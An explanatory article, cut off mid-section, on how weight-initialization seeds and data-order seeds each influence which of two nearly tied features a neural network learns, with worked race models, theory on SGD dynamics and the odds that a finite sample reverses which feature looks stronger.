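# Weight-initialization seeds and data-order seeds as separate causes of which features a neural network learns

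## What the two seeds control and what it means to learn one feature rather than another

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train it, a program runs labelled examples through the network, measures the errors and changes the weights slightly to reduce those errors. One complete training, from starting weights to final weights, is called a run. Because several steps of training use random numbers, two runs on the same data with the same settings produce different networks. Often their accuracy differs by a few tenths of a percentage point. But the two networks can also rely on different properties of the input, and then they may give different answers on inputs that don't resemble the training data.

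A computer's random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The *initialization seed* fixes the random starting values of the weights. The *order seed* fixes the order in which the training examples go into batches, the small groups the program processes together.

### Where chance enters a training run

For most of their experiments in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier on the 50,000 small training photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. In each run, the program draws the starting weights at random once, before the first training step, typically from a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on how many connections feed the layer. The weights cannot all start out equal, because units with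 identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical.

Then the program shuffles the 50,000 images and cuts them into batches of 512. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises the error fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. In its simplest form the update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t), B(t))

where w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, B(t) for the current batch, L for the error and η for the step size. After about 98 batches every image has had its turn. That is one epoch, and the program shuffles again. Summers and Dinneen trained for 500 epochs, which comes to nearly 49,000 updates. In the formula, the initialization seed sets w(0) and the order seed sets the whole list B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on. Each gradient depends on the weights that earlier steps left behind, so the same batches in another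 order lead to other final weights.

Data augmentation and dropout also draw random numbers inside this loop. Data augmentation alters each image before it enters the network, here with a random crop and left-right flip. Dropout, which many networks use, switches off a random subset of units at each step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Some programs draw the numbers for dropout from the same generator as the starting weights, so what a paper calls initialization randomness may include dropout.

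Unlike the other sources of variation, rounding has no seed. Computers store most numbers at limited precision and round after every operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a pretraining run that outsiders can audit, explains that a graphics processor may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial results in a pattern specific to the hardware. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two further causes: software that chooses among algorithms automatically, and "atomic" operations, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

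Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which makes a computation repeat exactly on the same machine in the same environment. *OPEN-1B* distinguishes this from bitwise reproducibility, which is stricter and requires the same result on different hardware. Summers and Dinneen measured a 0.003% discrepancy in the output of a single operation in cuDNN, the library of low-level routines they used. An experimenter can switch this noise off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but cannot control it with a seed.

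A rounding discrepancy of 0.003% is harmless in a single operation but grows over a whole training run. Summers and Dinneen repeated a run exactly, except that they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three epochs, one network had an accuracy of 41.27% and the other 30.85%. Both finished at about 90%, but similar final accuracy didn't mean the same predictions. Across 100 networks trained with such one-bit changes, pairs disagreed on 10.6% of the test images on average. An experimenter therefore has to keep the rounding fixed too in order to attribute a difference between runs to one of the two seeds.

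### The order of a dataset and the drawing of it

The 50,000 photographs were collected before any run began, so neither seed determines which examples are in the dataset. The order seed only permutes them. If a cue agrees with the label in 45,210 of the 50,000 images, it does so under every order seed, and by the end of an epoch every run has processed the same examples. Different order seeds produce different *prefixes*, the examples a network has seen up to a given point.

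Drawing a new dataset would change the count itself. In experiments with synthetic data, a third seed controls the example generator. A study that changes this seed together with the order seed changes both the training examples and their order, and cannot separate the two effects afterwards.

If a run stops before it has gone through its data once, the order seed determines which examples the network processes as well as their order. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note a similar effect in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, where models of different sizes processed different data, even though the data order was fixed, because they trained for different lengths of time.

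### Two cues that are right nine times in ten

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can use to predict the label. A *rule* is a feature together with the way the network applies it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built a convenient case: images that each contain one circle and one square, where the colour of either shape hints at the label. Simplify their set-up a little and let each shape be red or blue. Red suggests label A, blue suggests label B, and each shape's hint is right 90% of the time. If the two shapes mislead independently of each other, 1,000 images divide like this:

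| | Square right | Square wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Circle right** | 810 | 90 |
| **Circle wrong** | 90 | 10 |

A network that uses only the circle labels 900 of the 1,000 images correctly, and so does a network that uses only the square. Using both shapes does not improve on this. The shapes agree on 820 images, and following them gives the right label for 810. They disagree on the other 180, where each shape is right half the time, so the network can expect another 90 correct labels, for a total of 900.

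The 90% is the feature's *predictive strength*, meaning how often it gives the right label when used alone. Hermann and colleagues call this predictivity and define it as the probability that the label y matches the sign of the feature's value z, Pr(y = sign(z)). Its value over the whole population of possible images can differ from its value in a particular sample.

A network can favour one of two equally predictive features because features also differ in how easily a network can extract them, which Hermann and colleagues call availability. In their images, availability depends mostly on size. When both shapes predicted the label 90% of the time, a standard image network relied more on the larger one. When they made the circle four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even in cases where the circle predicted the label less well.

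In a *near tie*, two features have almost the same predictive strength and are about equally easy to learn. If the circle fills half the picture and the square is a speck, we would expect run after run to settle on the circle, whatever the seeds. If the shapes are the same size and their predictive strengths are 90.2% and 89.8%, the data barely favor one over the other, so the starting weights and the order of the examples can affect which one the network learns.

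In the real experiment, unlike in the table, the colours vary by degrees. A strong red is better evidence than a faint one, so a network does better if it uses both shapes, and its reliance on each can also vary by degrees. Hermann and colleagues score this reliance from −1 (the network relies only on the square) to +1 (it relies only on the circle), based on the network's answers to 900 probe inputs spread evenly over a 30-by-30 grid of values for the two features.

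### Finding out which cue a network uses

Ordinary test accuracy, measured on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, cannot show which shape a network has learned to use. The circle network and the square network both score about 90%. They give different answers on the 180 images in every 1,000 where the shapes disagree, but each gets half of those right, so the difference doesn't show up in their overall accuracy.

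To expose the difference, experimenters first remove every training example on which the two rules disagree. The result is *ambiguous training data*, which a network can fit perfectly with either rule. The experimenters then test the trained network only on inputs where the rules give opposite answers. This is an *out-of-distribution (OOD) test*, a test on inputs unlike the training data. If the experimenter counts the circle's answer as correct, the circle network scores 100% and the square network 0%.

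*Patterning* (2026) states the condition that every training example must satisfy both rules or neither. The paper borrows its task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained networks to judge strings of parentheses. Counting the parentheses and checking their nesting give the same answer on every training string, but opposite answers on a string such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not correctly nested. Every network in that study reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary held-out strings, whichever rule it had learned.

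Validation accuracy can also hide differences between seeds during training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) tracked 30 runs on a task of turning statements into questions. Training loss and validation accuracy followed a similar course in all of them until the loss levelled off. The OOD scores first fell to zero in every run, but later swung widely within many runs and differed a good deal between seeds.

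An OOD score near 0% or 100% is easy to interpret, but a score of 50% could mean that the network mixes the two rules or follows a third one that the experimenter did not think of. The test also identifies a rule only by its answers, so it can't distinguish between two networks that compute the same answers in different ways.

### What is still random in fine-tuning

Much of the research on seeds concerns fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on a large general dataset is trained further on a specific task. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the initialization seed sets far fewer starting values. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, and the seed set the starting values of a new output layer, which held 2,048 of the network's 340 million weights.

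Sometimes the new weights are in an adapter instead. LoRA, a common method, freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains that A is usually initialized randomly and B to zero. BA is then zero, so fine-tuning starts exactly at the pretrained model. If both matrices started at zero, their gradients would stay at zero and neither matrix would change. *HRP* (2025) confirms that pairing a zero matrix with a random one is widely used.

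So before training, every initialization seed gives a network with the same outputs. The seed takes effect at the first update. If G is the gradient with respect to the full matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ, and the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero because B is zero. After one plain gradient step with learning rate η, the correction BA equals −ηGAᵀA. The random matrix A therefore determines which part of G, the gradient set by the data, enters the correction.

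Some fine-tuning runs start with no random weights. If fine-tuning keeps the pretrained network's own output layer and adds nothing, the initialization seed has no weights to set, and only the order seed and the smaller sources of variation remain. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes its models, which judge whether two objects in an image are the same, this way. It attributes variation between runs to data batching alone, since the models start from fixed pretrained weights. Their out-of-distribution results still differed by seed. The attribution may be incomplete, though, because each pretrained network was also given a linear classifier, and such a layer normally starts from random values.

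### What published "seed variation" covers

A paper that reports a mean and a standard deviation over three seeds may not have varied every source of randomness a reader would assume, and often a single seed sets both the initialization and the data order. Hugging Face's Trainer, a widely used training program, has a separate data_seed setting, but according to the documentation quoted in the forum thread *If I specify the set_seed in the trainer utility*, the data sampler uses the general seed if data_seed is left empty. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) names batch order and parameter initialization as the two main routes by which a seed affects a fine-tuned model, and then varies a single seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed also sets both. The spread across such runs is real, but dividing it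 between the two causes requires further experiments.

In other papers the seed controls only initialization or only data order, sometimes by accident. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, used three seeds to train a model that handles images and text, and reported standard deviations. According to the appendix, the seed controlled weight initialization and dropout but not the Trainer's data shuffling, so all three runs used the 665,000 training samples in the same batches and the same order. Scores on one benchmark, the Chinese version of MMBench, still ranged from 69.7% to 71.1%. Data order caused none of that variation, though rounding may have caused some of it if the hardware was not in deterministic mode. One line of code that resets all the random number generators just before training starts would fix the seeding.

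Liu and Wu argue that their figures remain useful as a lower bound, because shuffling the data as well would "if anything" widen the spread. That is plausible, but they did not test it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) makes the comparison for small language models whose only sources of randomness were a "train seed" for initialization and a "data seed" for order. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five models, which is too few to rank values this close. The figures also measure only loss, and two networks with the same loss can rely on different features.

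Qiu and colleagues study how the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after rescaling. In their experiments on generated images, the seed controlled both initialization and data order. In their experiments on chess games and a synthetic regression task, they deliberately had the seed control only initialization and kept the data order fixed, "as is often done in practice", which also made data loading faster. They found the same collapse of the curves either way, so the choice did not undermine their result. However, the chess and regression runs cannot be used to tell how data order affects a network, because it did not vary between seeds.

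## How initial weights and example order can tip a close contest between features

In a near tie, either seed can determine which feature a network comes to rely on, but they act at different times. The initialization seed acts once, before the first update, by giving one feature slightly larger starting weights than the other. The order seed has a small effect at every step, because each batch happens to favour one feature or the other. A simple race between two growing features, with invented numbers, illustrates how these influences compare. It doesn't describe any particular network, though mathematicians have proved that some simplified networks behave in much the same way.

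### A race between two features

In the earlier example of images with a circle and a square, the amplitude a₁ measures how strongly the network's output depends on the circle's colour, and a₂ measures how strongly it depends on the square's. Random starting weights make both amplitudes tiny but unequal.

A colour influences the output through at least two layers of weights, and the correction to a weight in one layer is proportional to the weights it connects to in the other. A feature with twice the amplitude therefore receives about twice the correction, and both amplitudes grow like money at compound interest. At each step

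a₁(t+1) = a₁(t) · e^(η g₁(t))

where η is the learning rate (the step size) and g₁(t) is the growth rate of feature 1 on batch t. Feature 2 follows the same rule. Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, so after K steps

ln(a₁(K)/a₂(K)) = ln(a₁(0)/a₂(0)) + ηKΔ + η · (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_K)

The left side is feature 1's lead. On the right, ln(a₁(0)/a₂(0)) is its initial lead, which the initialization seed sets. Δ is the average difference between the two growth rates, so ηKΔ is the lead feature 1 gains by growing faster on average. Each ε is one batch's deviation from that average, and it depends on the order seed because that seed determines which examples are in the batch.

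Under the model's assumptions, the leading feature fits the labels after K steps and leaves no errors for the other feature to correct. The network then relies on feature 1 if the lead is positive and on feature 2 if it is negative.

To turn this into a probability, suppose the head start follows a bell curve across initialization seeds, centred on zero with standard deviation σ₀. Suppose also that the difference in growth rates has standard deviation σ from one example to the next. Its average over a batch of B examples then has variance σ²/B, and the sum over K independent batches has K times that. The lead after K steps has mean ηKΔ and variance σ₀² + η²Kσ²/B, which gives

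P(feature 1 wins) = Φ( ηKΔ / √(σ₀² + η²Kσ²/B) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Now set σ₀ = 0.5, σ = 1, B = 16 and Δ = 0.02, and compare many small steps with a few large ones:

| | η = 0.05, K = 200 | η = 0.5, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average lead from the real advantage** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Variance from initialization** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Variance from order** | 0.031 | 0.313 |
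| **Runs that feature 1 wins** | about 65% | about 60% |
| **Initialization's share of the variance** | about 89% | about 44% |
| **Order's share of the variance** | about 11% | about 56% |

Feature 1 is better in both columns, yet it loses 35% to 40% of the runs. Total growth is the same in both, since ηK = 10. The columns differ because the small steps average over 3,200 examples and the large ones over 320. For a fixed ηK, the variance from example order is proportional to η/B, so doubling the batch size has the same effect as halving the learning rate. With these numbers, the two seeds contribute equally at η = 0.4.

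Initial weights and example order have little effect on which feature wins unless the features are nearly tied. If Δ were 0.2 instead of 0.02, feature 1 would win more than 99% of the runs in either column.

The result also depends heavily on σ₀. If each amplitude is the square root of the sum of squares of n independent random weights, the head start has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for roughly four weights and 0.05 for 400. At 0.05, feature 1 wins about 86% of the runs in the left-hand column, and order accounts for about 93% of the variance. The model therefore can't establish which seed matters more in general.

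The initial weights and the example order both contribute to one feature's lead over the other, but only the sign of the total lead determines which feature the network learns. In the left-hand column, a head start of −0.2 exactly cancels the real advantage, so the example order decides the outcome and either feature is equally likely to win. With a head start of +0.5, an order bad enough to reverse the outcome almost never occurs. The same change of order seed can therefore change which feature the network learns from one set of starting weights and have no effect from another.

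### Exponential growth in a solvable network

The compound growth in the race comes from a calculation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studied deep linear networks. These networks pass the input through several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. They can compute only linear functions, but they learn in a nonlinear way because the layers' weights multiply one another.

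Saxe and colleagues broke the training data into separate input-output patterns, called modes, each with a strength s that measures how closely the input and output vary together. For a suitable class of starting weights, the strength u of a mode inside the network obeys

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. While u is small, the equation reduces to du/dt ≈ 2su/τ, which is exponential growth at a rate set by s. Growth then slows as u approaches s, so the full curve is S-shaped: a long period with little visible progress followed by a rapid rise.

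The solution shows how a higher starting value can offset lower strength. A mode of strength s is half learned after (τ/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀), where u₀ is its starting value. Saxe and colleagues started their simulations at u₀ = 10⁻⁶, from which a mode of strength 1 takes about 6.9τ to be half learned. A mode that is 2% weaker reaches its own halfway point at the same time if it starts 29% higher, which is not an unusual difference between two tiny random numbers.

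The formula assumes that the modes start out on separate combinations of hidden units. Small random weights break this assumption, but in simulations that started from them, the formula still gave a reasonable approximation, including for a nonlinear network on the same task. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) extended the approach to networks in which gates switch pathways on and off. A large network of this kind that starts from small, roughly balanced weights can also be described by one number for each mode.

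But in this exact solution, each mode grows on its own schedule without competing with the others, and the network eventually learns them all. For features to compete, something must stop the slower one from growing.

### How the leading feature suppresses the other

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, under which an example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. This probability is 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin in favour of the right label. It is 0.5 at the start, when m is zero, and 0.018 once the circle's colour has raised the margin to 4. The example's pull towards using the square has then fallen by 96%, although the square is as informative as before.

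*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units that classified points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position and learned a curved boundary. When the experimenters shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal position alone separated the classes by a small margin, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not make the network use it.

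Suppression is complete only if the winning feature accounts for every label, as it does on ambiguous training data. In the earlier table of 1,000 images, each shape was right 90% of the time. A network that uses only the circle settles at 90% confidence, which leaves a pull of 0.1 from each image where the circle is right and 0.9 from each image where it is wrong. If pulls from images where the square is wrong count as negative, the net pull towards the square is 144, compared with 400 at the start of training. So 36% of the original signal remains, including 81 from the 90 images where only the square is right. If training continues, the network will start to use the square as well. The race model, in which one feature wins outright, therefore describes training on ambiguous data better than training on data with two imperfect features that err independently.

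The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* also gives chance little role, and it does not explain how chance could decide between equally strong features. It applies to a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, and it shows that strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to a weaker one, which widens the difference between them. When the features are equally strong, the equations separate and neither feature suppresses the other. With weight decay, such a network has a single best solution, so the order of the examples cannot change which solution a fully trained run reaches.

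In *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA*, Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024) analysed a model in which the starting point can change the result. Noisy data contain several hidden directions in a space of N dimensions, and the algorithm adjusts an equal number of estimates, using one new observation per step. Each estimate starts with a correlation of about 1/√N with each direction. They proved that once one of these correlations passes a threshold, all the others involving the same estimate or direction shrink. Only then can the correlation between another estimate and direction start to grow, a process they call sequential elimination.

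The effect of a head start depends on p, the tensor order of the data. For p = 3, a correlation grows at a rate proportional to its square, so small early differences widen very fast. The pair with the largest product of signal strength and starting correlation wins. For p = 2, growth is exponential, as in the race. If the signal strengths differ by a fixed factor in this case, then in the limit of large N the estimates pick out the directions in order of strength, whatever the starting weights.

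The large-N limit favours the stronger direction because a larger N makes the race longer. A correlation that starts at 1/√N has to grow by a factor of √N, and the real lead grows throughout that time while the head start stays the same. For a near tie, however, N must be very large before the real lead matters more than the head start. With Δ = 0.02 and σ₀ = 0.5, the real lead equals one standard deviation of the head start only when ηK reaches 25, which requires about 5 × 10²¹ dimensions at a growth rate of 1. Ben Arous and colleagues left the case of strengths that differ by only a small factor to future work.

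They did solve the exact tie for p = 2. In that case, the estimates together recover the space that the tied directions span, but each estimate can be a blend of those directions rather than a single one. Because this model has as many estimates as directions, it eventually recovers every direction, at least when p is 3 or more or the strengths are well separated. Chance affects which estimate recovers which direction and when.

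### Starting overlap and gradient noise

In these theories each step uses a fresh random example, so gradient noise corresponds to the batch noise in the race. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) compares the effect of gradient noise with that of the starting weights for a network that has to find one hidden direction. It tracks the overlap, which is the correlation between the network's weights and that direction.

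Training starts with a search phase, in which the overlap is close to zero and the loss is nearly flat, followed by a rapid descent phase. The search takes longer when the loss is flatter near the start, and a number called the information exponent measures this flatness. When the exponent is 2, the overlap grows exponentially, as in the race between features. When it is 2 or more, the search uses almost all of the data.

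During the search, the initial weights and the example order both have small effects of a similar kind. The initial weights give a starting overlap of about 1/√N. Gradient noise changes the overlap at random, by a total of about δ√T/N after T steps of size δ. If the run uses α examples per dimension, so that T = αN, the noise is δ√α times as large as the starting overlap. The theorem guaranteeing success assumes steps small enough to make this ratio vanish. A similar ratio for the race, η√(K/B) · σ/σ₀, is about 0.35 in the left-hand column of the table and 1.1 in the right-hand column.

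Simulations in 3,000 dimensions show that chance matters most early in training. Runs from random starting weights went through the search phase at very different times, whereas runs that started from an overlap of 0.5 all stayed close to the theory's noise-free curve.

Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, then calculated how long the search takes when the label is the square of the input's component along a hidden direction. In a network with one hidden unit, the time to leave the plateau is proportional to

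ln(Td/μ₀ + 1 − T)

Here d is the number of dimensions, T is the fractional drop in error that counts as an exit, and μ₀ is d times the squared starting overlap, typically about 1. For d = 3,000 and T = 0.1, a run whose starting overlap is ten times smaller than typical takes about 1.8 times as long to exit. Gradient noise had much less effect. When Arnaboldi and colleagues repeated runs from the same starting weights, the paths varied but the exit times barely changed.

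This result concerns when the network learns, since there is only one direction to find, so it doesn't prove that initialization decides which of two features a network learns. The problem does contain one exact tie, because the hidden direction and its opposite produce identical labels. But the exit time depends on the square of the overlap, so it is the same whichever of them the network finds. In the 2024 work by Ben Arous and colleagues, the starting correlation does settle a tie of this sort. For p = 2 and well-separated strengths, its sign determines whether an estimate finds a direction or its opposite.

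In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and reports the remainder after division by a fixed prime, such as 23. Networks learn the task with waves of particular frequencies, any of which would work, so the frequencies are tied. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that the starting weights determine which frequency dominates, through a "larger-grows-faster" feedback. But its equations describe smooth training without batches, so the order of the examples plays no part in them.

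The results that favour initialization all assume small steps or none at all. In *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) found a critical step size below which training follows the smooth path of gradient descent on the average loss. At the critical size, a correction appears that can change where training ends up. In some of their examples, training from random starts reached poor solutions with a probability that did not shrink as the dimension grew.

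*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) examines the plateau at this critical size. With an information exponent of 3 or more, random fluctuations in the overlap tend to fall back towards their average. With an exponent of 2, they can instead drive the overlap away from the plateau, depending on the step size and the noise in the data. The theory therefore matches the race on the main point, which is that the starting weights determine the outcome when steps are small, and the sequence of examples has more influence when steps are larger. Differences in step size may be one reason experiments disagree about which seed matters more.

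### Reordering the same examples

In the race, every batch is a fresh draw, but an order seed only permutes a fixed dataset. If the K steps cover the whole dataset exactly once, the ε terms have the same sum under every order, so the order seed's push is zero. For a dataset of n examples, the variance from order is multiplied by about 1 − KB/n. The left-hand column of the table uses 3,200 examples, so the variance falls by about 6% if the dataset has 50,000 examples and by half if it has 6,400. The order seed therefore has the most influence when the race ends early in the first epoch, because the examples seen so far still differ between orders. Those few examples can even reverse which feature looks stronger.

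Order has some effect even when two runs have processed exactly the same examples. Suppose a network trains on batch A and then batch B. The first step changes the weights at which the second gradient is computed, which adds a small correction of η²H_B g_A, where g_A is the gradient of A and H_B describes how B's gradient changes with the weights. In the opposite order, the correction is η²H_A g_B. The main terms, −ηg_A and −ηg_B, are the same either way. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the effect of reordering the same batches is therefore proportional to the square of the learning rate.

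Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, showed that the optimizers most people use make the effect of swapping examples directly proportional to the learning rate. Momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so each gradient takes effect over many steps. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, by the end of a 16-step window the first gradient has had 81.5% of its full effect and the last only 10%, so swapping them changes the result. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, has the same kind of running average and also divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients.

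To measure this, Sweeney fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics and code, and saved the complete state of the weights and the optimizer. From that state he replayed the same 16 steps in different orders at several learning rates, with deterministic arithmetic, and calculated the variance of the result across orders. On a log-log plot of this variance against the learning rate, the slope was 4.00 for SGD, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW. Halving the learning rate therefore cut the variance by a factor of 16 under SGD, 4 under momentum and about 3.6 under AdamW.

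These slopes measure how quickly order noise fades as the learning rate falls, not how large it is at any one rate. They come from one model and one pair of text types. In a broader set of tests, where each learning rate had its own warm-up, the slopes were 3.83 for SGD and 1.20 for AdamW. Sweeney attributes the lower AdamW figure mainly to the warm-up, because it left the model in a different state at each learning rate. In both sets of tests, the slopes differ widely between optimizers with and without memory. The SGD result also fits *Learning to Shuffle* (2026), in which several ways of shuffling became almost indistinguishable at very small learning rates.

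In a long run, momentum has a weaker effect than the 16-step window suggests. When the window ends, 90% of the last gradient's effect is still in the running average and is applied over the next few dozen steps. If the gradients stayed the same in either order, they would all end up with equal weight, and the difference between orders would disappear. AdamW divides by recent gradient size, which prevents an exact cancellation. Still, reordering examples within a window seems less likely to decide a close contest between features early in training than a difference in which examples the network has processed.

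Sweeney also showed that order can change the result of a practical comparison. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps on either an equal mix of mathematics and code or a 70/30 mix, with 25 order seeds for each. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the mix with the worse average did better in 16.5% of the possible pairs of runs. This rose to 33.0% at 0.0001 and 43.7% at 0.0002. He calculated that reliably detecting a true difference of one standard deviation of the order noise takes about 16 seeds per mix. However, he measured loss, not which features the models used.

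Shuffling keeps order effects small by making them point in random directions. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) explains that under fresh shuffles their total grows like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. If every epoch repeats the same order, the effects can point in a consistent direction and their total can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

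He tested this on modular arithmetic with a prime of 9,973. Two fixed orders, one of them chosen at random, led to 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs. Networks trained on the same data with a new shuffle each epoch had reached 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. The successful networks used a frequency that matched the structure of the order, and the same frequency appeared whatever the initial weights. In the proof for modular addition, by contrast, the initial weights determine the frequency.

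LeDoux also attributes about 85% of each epoch's accumulated gradient size to order, even under ordinary shuffling. Sweeney points out that a large share of the individual gradients need not produce a large difference in the final weights, because the effects can cancel. For designing experiments, it is more useful to know that an order seed may have much more influence if the program shuffles once and repeats that order than if it reshuffles every epoch.

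### Where the race model breaks down

In the model, each feature's amplitude grows independently of the other's until the race ends. Real features often share hidden units. In the full equations of Saxe and colleagues, modes that share units push each other apart, except with the special starting weights that the simple formula assumes. When features interact this way, each one's growth depends on the other's amplitude throughout, so the head start, the real advantage and the batch noise no longer add up as separate terms.

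Adaptive optimizers undermine compound growth. Because AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far per step as a weight with a large one. Suppose two amplitudes start at 0.0010 and 0.0005 and each gains 0.001 per step. After 100 steps they reach 0.1010 and 0.1005, so the larger has gone from twice the smaller to only half a percent above it. A real difference in growth rates would also have had little effect. Noise from the batches could then matter more than the formula predicts. Suppression does not depend on compound growth, which may be why switching to the related optimizer Adam made no difference in the toy example of *Gradient Starvation*.

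The model also ends at step K, so it leaves out any later switch between features. In a deep linear network with room for only one of two modes, every resting point except the one with the stronger mode is unstable. The initial weights can favor the weaker mode for a while, but training eventually replaces it with the stronger one. Larger networks can switch late too. In grokking, for example, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The later swings in out-of-distribution scores among the 30 runs on forming questions also suggest late switching. In runs like these, the feature that leads early may not be the one the finished network uses.

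## How a finite sample can reverse which feature looks stronger

In the race model, the better feature had a fixed, real advantage. But a network learns only from the examples it processes, and in a limited number of them the better feature can predict the label less accurately than the weaker one. In the earlier example of images with one circle and one square, suppose the circle's colour gives the right label for 91% of all possible images and the square's colour for 90%. If a researcher collects 1,000 such images, there is more than a one in five chance that the square's colour will be right more often in that dataset.

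### Three levels of predictive strength

The 91% and 90% are the features' predictive strengths in the population. A particular training set has its own percentages, perhaps 90.4% for the circle and 90.9% for the square, and so does every prefix of that set.

| Level | What fixes it | Can it differ between runs on the same dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| **Population** | The process that generates the images | No |
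| **Training set** | The drawing of the data | No |
| **Prefix** | The order seed, given the training set | Yes, except at the end of an epoch |

The initialization seed does not affect any of these figures. It can influence which shape the network learns to use, but not how often either shape gives the correct answer.

In an experiment that varies only the seeds, all the runs share one dataset. If the square happens to predict the label best in that dataset, it has that advantage in every run, which shifts the average across runs without adding variation between seeds. If 70% of the runs end up using the square, networks may find it easier to learn, or this dataset may just have favoured it. Running more seeds won't show which explanation is right. The experimenter has to count how often each shape predicts the label correctly in the dataset, or draw a new one.

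### The odds of a reversal

Each image scores +1 if only the circle gives the correct label, −1 if only the square does, and 0 if both or neither do. The average score over n images is the circle's accuracy minus the square's in that sample. The average over the population is the true gap in predictive strength, written here as Δ (in the race model, Δ was the gap in growth rates).

The squared score is 1 when exactly one shape is right and 0 otherwise, so its average is d, the share of images on which exactly one shape is right. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, or d − Δ². Averaging over n independent images divides this by n:

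Var(lead in the sample) = (d − Δ²)/n

Medical statisticians use the same formula for matched pairs of patients. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, analyze a study of 60 pairs of patients with severe sepsis, in which one patient per pair also had a fungal infection. In 20 pairs only the infected patient died, and in 8 only the uninfected patient died. So Δ is 12/60 = 0.2 and d is 28/60 = 0.467, and the formula gives a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of 0.084, the figure they report. McNemar's test, which *TRIAGE* describes as a way to compare two classifiers on the same data, also relies on the cases where exactly one of them is right.

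If the circle and the square mislead independently, only the circle is right on 0.91 × 0.10 = 9.1% of images, and only the square on 0.09 × 0.90 = 8.1%. That makes d = 0.172 and Δ = 0.01. In a sample of 1,000, the circle leads by 10 images on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is about 13 images. The lead roughly follows a bell curve, so

P(reversal) ≈ Φ(−Δ√n / √(d − Δ²))

| Number of images | Standard error of the lead | Chance that the square looks stronger |
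|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.6 points | about 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | about 22% |
| 4,650 | 0.6 points | about 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | under 1% |

The figure of 4,650 comes from requiring the true gap to be at least 1.645 standard errors, which means n ≥ 1.645²(d − Δ²)/Δ². Because the gap Δ is squared in the denominator, the required n grows quickly as the gap shrinks. For the earlier near tie of 90.2% and 89.8%, keeping reversals under 5% takes about 30,400 images.

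A reversal is also less likely when the two features are wrong on the same images. If the circle and the square are both wrong on 8% of images, only the circle is right on 2% and only the square on 1%. Then d falls to 0.03, and the chance of a reversal in 1,000 images drops from 22% to about 3%. If the square is never right when the circle is wrong, it cannot come out ahead in any sample. Independent errors are close to the worst case, since d cannot exceed 0.19 for features of this accuracy.

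Copies of an image don't count towards n, so a dataset of 10,000 images made by repeating 1,000 originals ten times still has a 22% chance of favouring the wrong shape.

### What the order seed adds, and when it cancels

A prefix is also a sample, but the order seed draws it from the training set without replacement, so an image that has been used cannot appear again until the next epoch. If the early batches contain more than their share of images that favour the square, fewer remain for the rest of the epoch.

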